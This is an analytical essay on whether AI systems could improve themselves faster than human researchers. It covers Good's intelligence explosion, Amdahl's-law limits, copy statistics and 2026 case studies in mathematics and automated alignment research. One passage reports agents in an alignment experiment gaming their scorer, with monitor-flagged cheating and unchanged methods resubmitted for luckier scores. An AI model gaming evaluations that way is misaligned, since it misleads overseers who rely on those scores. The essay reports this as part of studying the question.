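# Why an AI system might search its design space faster than humans can, and the limits of that argument

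## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one. Writers on computing have discussed the idea since the late 1950s, and by 2026 AI companies were using their current models for a growing share of the work of building the next ones. According to one argument, improving an AI system is a search in which someone proposes a change, builds it, tests it and keeps it if it helps. A machine that thinks quickly, never tires and runs in many copies should therefore get through the search faster than people do. The main difficulty is testing, which takes time and hardware, gives noisy results and misses some faults.

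### What there is to search

A design space is the set of all the ways someone could build an AI system. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, it includes the weights, the training method, the training data and the scaffold. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The training method is the layout of the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Engineers can edit a scaffold directly, like any other software, but nobody writes weights by hand, so engineers usually change them by changing the data or the method and training again. A self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to any of these things, either in itself or in its successor.

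The design space is so large that no team has the time or computing power to test every combination of choices. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the open-source AI company trained a model with three billion weights, lists some of the parts a team could change: the attention mechanism, the activation functions, the optimizer, the normalization scheme, and the mix of data. Changing any one of these is a possible experiment, but they interact, so a change that helps in one setting may do nothing in another.

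Researchers instead start with a proven design, the incumbent, and change one thing to get a candidate. They train the candidate with little compute, often at a small scale, and compare its scores with the incumbent's. If the candidate does better at what the team cares about, or runs faster or more stably without getting noticeably worse, it becomes the new incumbent, and the team makes the next change to it. Hugging Face states the rule as "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." Each round of this process is a research cycle, and the evaluator is whatever does the scoring, whether a benchmark, a person or another model.

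The rule exists because reasoning alone does badly here. For example, adding a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training data. Hugging Face's explanation is that they are too specialized and too narrow in style. The team therefore wants experiments to run fast, so that it can test more ideas, and to distinguish good setups from bad ones reliably. It also reports that iteration speed is what sets successful teams apart. A team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. This is half of the argument about AI, and it comes from people who were giving advice on training rather than defending a prediction.

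AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering (code, infrastructure and supervising training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and it could match or beat skilled people at running experiments that someone else had specified. People were still better at choosing problems and judging which results to trust, though Anthropic described the human role as narrowing at every step.

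### From Good to Bach

The idea of machines that design machines goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) remarked that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine." In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He predicted that an "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also observed that machines could exchange information much faster than a human committee, whose members have to talk. An editor of the volume cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that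 even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

The most quoted version of the argument is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

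The conclusion in that passage follows mostly from the definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines, so Good doesn't need to explain how it finds a better design or how it knows that it has found one. Yet he knew that design involves trials. He writes in the paper's introduction that choosing the parameters of such a machine, and even the philosophy behind it, will take "speculation, theory, and experiment," but he leaves experiment out when he later describes the explosion.

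An argument from search speed doesn't require ultraintelligence. It requires only a machine that is about as good at research as a capable person and that also runs faster, or longer, or in greater numbers. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what greater numbers might achieve. The paper is about emulations, hypothetical programs that copy the workings of a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. In one of the two uses it describes for copying emulations, an employer saves an emulation at its most rested and alert, starts a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, but as a one-time gain.

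The other use accumulates improvements over generations. An experimenter gives thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, tests how each performs, builds the template for the next generation from the best, and deletes the rest to free the hardware. The experimenter could also test alterations to the emulated brain this way, imitating the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of those alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The scheme could still work because failures are easy to delete, but it needs a test that can pick out the few successes.

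Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the scheme to artificial intelligence in general. A digital mind with access to its own source code could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, and delete the copies whose changes were harmful or made no difference. Fatigue need not slow the work, since a designer could leave boredom out of an artificial mind from the start. Sotala noted that this approach requires enough hardware to run the copies and a mind that understands its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. Without that understanding, the mind could still explore related designs systematically, but more slowly.

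Sotala also conceded that some modifications "could produce unseen long-term problems." The proposed remedy is to test each copy intensively over an extended period. This is reasonable, but it takes time, which the copies were supposed to save. If a fault appears only after long operation, running more copies side by side does not reveal it any sooner. Running the copies faster shortens the wait only if the fault arises from the copy's own computation rather than from its interactions with the outside world, which does not speed up.

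By 2015, the advantages had become a standard list, which *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) credits to Sotala and others. AI systems would work longer than human programmers because they need no breaks or sleep. Their owners could duplicate them instantly. Their source code, unlike DNA, is quick to edit, and many copies could pursue one goal with little overhead. The list includes no estimates of how large these advantages would be.

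Yampolskiy also distinguished two ways a program might look for a better version of itself. It might go through every possible string of code up to some length and select those it can prove are improvements, which would work in theory but not in practice. Or it might have enough scientific competence to "engineer and test its own replacement." The search argument is about the second kind of program, but hardly anything on the list of advantages concerns how well such a program could distinguish good changes from bad ones by testing them. Yampolskiy raises difficulties with testing elsewhere in the paper, among the possible limits to self-improvement.

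James Bach, a software tester from outside the field, had pressed the point earlier in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007). Bach complained that people who were not testers had thought up the singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to increase its own. Bach asked what the features of an artificial intelligence are, how anyone would test them, and how anyone would know that they were reliable. Bach also asked why we should expect a narrow intelligence that redesigns itself to do a good job rather than a terrible one. Bach declined to take the idea seriously until someone produced "a workable test plan for the Singularity."

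Parts of this have aged badly. Bach assumed that AI meant doing narrow tasks very fast, and pointed out that a chess computer cannot help with your taxes, but the general-purpose models of 2026 are not narrow in that way. Bach also argued that a master program would need an even more masterful program to debug it, and so on without end. That regress does not follow, because checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. For example, an evaluator can time two programs accurately without being able to write either.

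Bach's demand for a test plan has lasted better. In replies to readers, Bach said that testing an emulated brain would require test data, infrastructure, scenarios, procedures, time and, above all, something like a specification known to represent the human mind. The schemes of copying and testing that Shulman and Sotala later described are the nearest thing to an answer in the early literature, but neither paper specifies in any detail what the tests would contain or how anyone would check them. Bach took a milder position in the replies than in the post, hoping for a gradual singularity in which many small reliability problems act as a brake and give people time to adjust.

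### The argument in premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in full. Put together from their pieces, it runs as follows.

1. Improving an AI system is a search through its design space.
2. The pace of the search depends on how many candidates the searcher can propose and test in a given time.
3. An AI with the skill of a human researcher would work faster than the human, would not tire, and could run as many copies.
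4. Tests reliably separate the changes that help from the changes that do not.
5. Therefore such an AI would find improvements faster than human researchers do.

The account of search resembles how practitioners describe their own work, and few people would dispute that software can be copied and does not get tired. There is a gap between the second premise and the third, though. Speed and copying let an AI propose more changes, but whether they let it test more depends on how much hardware it has and how long each test takes.

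The fourth premise, about tests, is the one that writers usually leave unstated. Good's famous paragraph doesn't mention tests. Shulman and Sotala describe schemes that depend on them, but mostly assume that enough testing will work. The omission matters because without this premise the argument shows only that an AI would change itself faster, not that it would improve faster. Suppose the evaluator sometimes prefers a candidate that scored better without being better, an error that one may call a false promotion. A searcher that goes through a hundred times as many candidates has a hundred times as many chances to make that error, and it collects bad changes along with the good ones.

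### Faster than people, or explosively fast

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that an AI would search its design space faster than human researchers do (the relative claim). Good's explosion, at least as later writers have understood it, also requires the AI to search fast enough for its abilities to grow explosively (the absolute claim). The absolute claim does not follow from the relative one. John Danaher made much the same point in a 2013 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Sotala's paper. He argued that the advantages form a reasonably strong case that AI would outdo people, but are "not quite enough in themselves," because someone still has to show that they could feed a runaway process.

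*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines how much further improvement a system gets by using the improvements it has already made. The paper borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. In AI, *k* is roughly the amount of new improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* stays at 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to a gain of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total approaches 2. In general, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) for any *k* below 1. A machine that completes each round a hundred times faster than people will approach 2 a hundred times sooner, but it will never exceed 2. The relative claim is therefore true of that machine, but the absolute claim is not.

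Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. When applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The figures are illustrative, but such diminishing returns are familiar to people who have optimized software.

Yudkowsky calls the case of *k* below 1 a fizzle, *k* slightly above 1 combustion (steady compounding like that of the world economy), and *k* well above 1 an explosion. He defends the explosion case on the ground that people have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to get bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. He still treats the size of *k* as an open problem, and notes that many have since questioned what Good thought unquestionable. Sotala, whose list of advantages did much to support the argument, did not rely much on an explosion either. He concluded that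 scenarios in which an AI becomes dominant within weeks or hours had perhaps received too much attention, since digital minds that develop over years or decades could also be dangerous.

Unreliable tests weaken the absolute claim more than the relative one. An AI can wrongly adopt some candidates, as human teams do, and still outpace human researchers over a single research cycle, as long as its gains outweigh those mistakes. In a runaway process, each adopted candidate designs and judges the next, so a mistake in one round can weaken the designer or the judge in every later round.

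## How much do speed, tirelessness and copying add?

Suppose for now that every test score is exact, so nobody adopts a change that doesn't help. The claim that an AI system might search faster than humans then rests on speed, tirelessness and copying. All three help, but by less than you would expect from the raw numbers, and their effects overlap.

### Serial speed

Comparisons of speed often start with hardware. A transistor switches billions of times a second, roughly ten million times as fast as a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times a second. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that an artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, may think up to a million times faster than a person.

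But thinking speed depends on how many operations a thought takes as well as on how fast neurons or transistors switch, and nobody knows that number. The brain has some 86 billion neurons working at once, and a large language model does billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word. Sotala collected estimates of the computing power a mind would need, which ranged from 10¹¹ operations a second for an efficiently designed AI to 10²⁵ for a detailed copy of a human brain. On paper, the same computer could run the efficient AI a hundred trillion times as fast as the brain copy.

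Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a benchmarking firm's comparison of two leading models of 2026, lists their writing speeds as 66 and 69 tokens a second at their highest effort setting. That is about 3,000 words a minute, some 20 times as fast as people talk and 75 times as fast as an ordinary typist. However, at that setting GPT-6 Astra takes 265 seconds to begin its answer and Claude Fable 5.1 takes 191, mostly because they reason first. At its lowest setting GPT-6 Astra begins after 2.4 seconds, but its score on the firm's index of ten tests drops from 53 to 46.

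Speed also depends on the hardware that runs the model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on chips made by Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 23 times the speed of the model's median provider.

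A model reads much faster than it writes, because it can take in many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. The research group Epoch AI gave several models long texts and timed how long each took to reply with the single word "OK". GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15 seconds for 850,000 tokens, which a person would need more than 40 hours to read. The test did not measure how well the models understood the texts.

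Whole tasks take longer than these rates suggest. In coding tests by the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run. Claude Opus 5 succeeded equally often but took 9.7 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, which is enough time to write a full-length novel at 66 tokens a second.

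Even an exact figure for the speed of thought would not give the speed of research, because much of a research cycle is not thought. The computer architect Gene Amdahl dealt with a similar problem in 1967, when he asked how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose a fraction *f* of a job can go *n* times faster and the rest cannot go any faster. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job as

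1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

The unchanged part still takes 1 − *f* of the original time, and the part that got faster now takes *f*/*n* of it.

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on thinking and coding, 50 on running the experiment and 10 on judging the result. Suppose also that an AI does the thinking, coding and judging 50 times faster, a figure between the talking and typing comparisons above. Then *f* is 0.5, *n* is 50, and the speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.01), or 1.96. The 50 hours of mental work shrink to one, but the experiment still takes 50, so the cycle takes 51. Faster mental work can at most halve the cycle, and making it 5,000 times faster instead of 50 would save less than one more hour.

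This division of hours is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If the experiment takes 10 of the 100 hours, the same AI finishes the cycle in just under 12 hours, about 8.5 times as fast. If the experiment takes 90 hours, the AI is only 11% faster. Sotala remarked that a mind with a 10% speed advantage gains more than an extra month over a year, but that holds only if all of its work speeds up. In the original 100-hour cycle, thinking 10% faster saves about four and a half hours.

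Amdahl's limit rises if someone shortens the slow part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. The company estimates the duration of a coding task by adding the time spent writing, reading, running tools and waiting for the network. During training, its engineers realized that the model accounted for only part of the delay, and they cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and the server by 80%. Researchers could likewise look for smaller experiments that answer the same question. Testing less also saves time, but it is riskier. By default, Codex-Spark makes minimal edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

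An AI could also use its speed to plan better experiments instead of finishing sooner. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. An AI that kept to the 100-hour cycle could put the equivalent of 2,500 hours of human thought into each experiment, compared with a person's 50. Amdahl's law does not capture this benefit, which depends on how much extra planning improves an experiment that is already well planned.

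### Working hours

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a researcher who never stopped would work 4.2 times as long. Research would speed up by less than that, because experiments already run while people are at home. OpenAI says its researchers commonly launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning.

If a researcher who works from nine to five starts the 100-hour cycle on a Monday, the 40 hours of thinking and coding fill the working week. The experiment runs from five on Friday until Sunday evening. Judging the result takes all of Monday and the first two hours of Tuesday. The cycle therefore takes 194 hours by the calendar, compared with 100 for a machine that works at the same speed without a break. Tirelessness speeds up this cycle by a factor of 1.9, less than half of 4.2, because the experiment ran over the weekend.

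Tirelessness adds even less if the machine also thinks 50 times faster. It would finish thinking and coding at 9:48 on Monday morning, wait for the experiment until Wednesday, and finish judging the result at noon that day. All its work would fall within office hours, so being able to work around the clock would save no time in this case. Together, speed and tirelessness cut the cycle from 194 hours to 51, a factor of 3.8. This is far below the 210 obtained by multiplying 50 by 4.2, because both advantages shorten the same part of the cycle.

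Several cycles can overlap if there is enough hardware to run more than one experiment at a time. Both people and AI systems then get more results per week, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

Long, uninterrupted work also requires memory. OpenAI says its leading models of early 2026 can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. These models do not get bored, but they can process only a limited amount of text at once. Codex, the company's coding agent, condenses the record of its work before it reaches 272,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI. A model that writes 66 tokens a second would produce that much in about 70 minutes. In a week of continuous writing, the agent would have to condense its record well over a hundred times, and it may lose some detail each time.

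### Copies

Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, whereas a copied mind needs only hardware to run on. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, because one machine can quickly pass the contents of its memory to another. Hardware still limits the number of copies. Sotala estimated that a mind able to hijack as many personal computers as the best malware of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself.

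Suppose each copy proposes one idea, and the value of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About one idea in six is more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread) above the average, and about one in 740 is more than three above it. If tests are perfect, the searcher can always identify the best idea. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average that idea is expected to be, first for independent ideas and then for ideas with a correlation of 0.75.

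| Number of ideas | Best idea, if independent | Best idea, if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The value of the best idea grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of ideas. Suppose the average idea has no effect and one standard deviation is a 1% cut in the cost of training. The best of 100 independent ideas then cuts the cost by 2.5%, and the best of a million, 10,000 times as many, cuts it by 4.9%, slightly less than double.

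However, copies of one model do not have independent ideas, because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. They tend to favor the same proposals and overlook the same alternatives. A simple way to model this is to treat the value of each idea as the sum of a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every idea's value equally, so only differences in the separate parts affect how much is gained by picking the best idea. If the correlation between the values is ρ, the standard deviation of the separate parts is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole. For a correlation of 0.75 this is √0.25, or one half, which is why the last column of the table is half the one before it.

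At that correlation, the best idea from a million copies is slightly worse than the best from a hundred independent thinkers. The 0.75 is only an assumption. The owner of the copies could reduce the correlation by giving them different instructions or training, much as Shulman's scheme gave emulations different kinds of education. Human researchers are not independent either, since they read the same papers and follow the same fashions.

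Raising the average quality of ideas often helps more than increasing their number. With 1,000 independent ideas, raising the average by one standard deviation helps as much as having about 50 times as many. A model with better judgement about what to try could therefore outperform a far larger number of copies of a weaker one.

The table may also undervalue copying, because it assumes that the searcher keeps only one idea. That assumption fits ideas that compete for the same place in the design, such as two procedures for adjusting the weights. But if ideas concern different parts of the system and their effects add up, the searcher can keep every change that helps, and the total gain grows in proportion to the number of ideas. Most real cases probably lie between these two, because the parts of a model interact, as Hugging Face's advice on training makes clear.

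Assuming a normal distribution also lowers the estimated gain from having more ideas, because it makes extremely good ideas extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose the chance that an idea is worth more than some large amount *x* falls only as 1/*x*². The value of the best idea then grows with the square root of the number of ideas, so going from 100 independent ideas to 10,000 makes the best one about ten times as valuable. Under the normal distribution, the same increase raises the best idea's value by only about half. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, mattered far more than most changes to AI systems, which is some reason to expect heavy tails. Copying would then add much more, though copies with a shared blind spot might all miss the most valuable idea.

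Copies could also work on each other's ideas. Solomonoff suggested that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than *n*. Scientists have to compress their thoughts into words to share them, but the parts of one large machine could have direct access to everything in the others. Today's language models mostly exchange text, as people do, so this advantage is largely hypothetical for them.

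### The speed explosion

All these calculations hold the machine's speed fixed. In a speed explosion, AI systems design better computers, run on them faster or in greater numbers, and so develop the next generation of computers sooner.

Solomonoff wrote down equations for a version of this. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Spending on AI researchers at a rate *R* enlarges the community:

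d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.

The community in turn makes computing cheaper:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

With *A* set to 0.1733, computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as the community stays at its original size. Combining the two equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that the community would then become infinitely large after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

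He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. The weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

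In these equations, the number of researchers grows. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky for a version in which the researchers speed up. In this version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … equals 4, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out, but argues that speed might still go far beyond the human level. He also notes that Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

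The series assumes that the entire design cycle speeds up. Under Amdahl's law, any part that does not speed up limits how short the cycle can become. Sotala named the time needed to build the computers as one possible bottleneck. Suppose construction takes six months of the original two years and never gets faster. The other 18 months halve with each generation, so successive cycles take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching six. The total time has no finite limit, so speed never becomes infinite. But speed would still end up doubling about every six months, or growing roughly a thousandfold every five years, so a fixed delay does not by itself defeat the absolute claim.

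### Would a faster mind be a better one?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objects that speed alone does not bring more intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which Walsh doubts a higher clock speed can replace.

He adapted the dog from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are more than just faster. He allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone rewired it before speeding it up. Chalmers similarly does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase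 in intelligence.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. He says that people have trained animals to use some sign language and do basic arithmetic, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He answers the objection that a dog lacks the necessary brain structures by arguing that some people missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognize live speech but could if it ran faster. He also argues that a faster thinker would score higher on IQ tests, which are mostly timed.

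A faster processor can be enough when a computer already has a working program. To recognize speech, for example, the computer needs only to run its program quickly enough to keep up with the speaker. A dog has no procedure for playing chess, so running its mind faster would not supply one. Thousands of years of training might, but the training would change the dog, which is closer to Vinge's rewiring than to pure speed. Yampolskiy concedes part of Walsh's point. He says that buying more or faster hardware is not recursive self-improvement, because it does not make a system better at improving itself. To improve itself recursively, the system would have to engineer new hardware or find new algorithms.

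The relative claim holds despite the objection because it assumes an AI that already has a human researcher's skill. *AGI Safety Literature Review* also argues that brain emulation weakens the dog argument, since speeding up an emulated person would not be like speeding up a dog. The objection is stronger against an AI that matches people at only some of the work. At Anthropic in 2026, for example, people were still better at judging which results to trust. If people still do the 10 hours of judging in the 100-hour cycle, an AI that does the thinking and coding 50 times faster shortens the cycle to 60.8 hours instead of 51, and no further speedup can bring it below 60.

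## What have fast machine searches achieved so far?

The results of fast searches have depended heavily on their evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their own output. It ranked evaluators from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work. The systems with more reliable evaluators had improved more.

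Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, saw a similar pattern when they counted improvement loops, in which a system repeatedly changes itself and keeps the changes that score better. Of 55 loops in 22 fields, 53 relied on a software test, an answer key, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. Fields where results were harder to check had fewer loops, even among fields where models had similar ability (a correlation of −0.67). Among fields with similar checking, the link between model ability and the number of loops was weaker (0.45) and could be due to chance. These correlations cover only 17 fields, so they are suggestive at best.

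### Mathematics

Mathematics has an almost ideal evaluator. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it will reject the proof if any step fails. Thousands of wrong attempts therefore use up computing time but do no other harm.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large machine search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

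Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper bound for the group, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a typist some 20,000 working years. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long people would have needed, because nobody knows how much of the agents' work was useful.

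OpenAI's staff steered the search at several points. They chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups, so that some agents tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in around 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it, and gave them the solution to the easier problem to learn from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them. These steps counter the tendency of copies to have the same ideas.

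The search was also expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, and the software developer Simon Willison calculated that they would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

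Credit for the result is in dispute. OpenAI began the search after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumor turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule this out. The rumor may also have helped OpenAI by suggesting that such problems were within reach.

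Another result from 2026 needed far less computing. A 3-SAT problem consists of a row of on-off switches and a set of rules, each involving three of the switches. The solver has to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the running time of any method for solving 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose running time grows more slowly than *c*ⁿ for any number *c* above 1.

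An internal Claude model found the core of the method with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A single copy writing 66 tokens a second could produce 14 million tokens in about 59 hours, so running many copies may have contributed little to this discovery. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote more than 9,000 times as many tokens.

Lean also checked this proof, but the check guarantees only that the steps prove the theorem as written in the file. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains that a reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the file matches the one in the paper.

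### AI research with a score to raise

Both of those searches looked for proofs. A search for better AI systems rarely has an evaluator as reliable as a proof checker, but some research problems come with a score that a computer can calculate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Public benchmarks already measured each fault.

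For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent looked at earlier papers and the scores so far, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

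The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a model that went from 60% to 90% would score 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each fault also had one held-out benchmark that the agents never saw.

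According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered, because when the agents had only one score to raise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

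The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

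However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents tested roughly 150 methods for each fault and built on the best ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

The scoring rule made revision especially valuable because a method that improved four benchmarks but not the fifth scored zero. An agent could see this result and repair the method on its next attempt, while a researcher who submitted only once had no chance to do so. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

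The agents' lead in the deception results is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The number of attempts could explain part of that lead. If people and agents drew their ideas from the same bell curve, the best of 150 ideas would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of six about 1.3.

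The experiment is better evidence for the value of many quick tests than for the quality of the agents' ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique, which they refined over many attempts. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not score better, and starting agents from a human researcher's idea did not help either. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 records of agents' work it checked, and the team excluded those cases. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

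A further test came closer to an AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten faults in a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of its usual safety training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Anthropic measured only these ten faults and did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

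Much AI safety research has no score of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many of the field's important tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A fast search would then produce convincing results that gave people more confidence than the evidence justified.

Figures on how much of a company's work AI does are even harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, counting code that the company accepted. Claude therefore wrote more than four times as much of that code as people did. An 80% share could mean that people wrote as much as before while total output grew fivefold, or that total output stayed the same and people now wrote a fifth of it. The share also doesn't show how much the added code improved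 the next model.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

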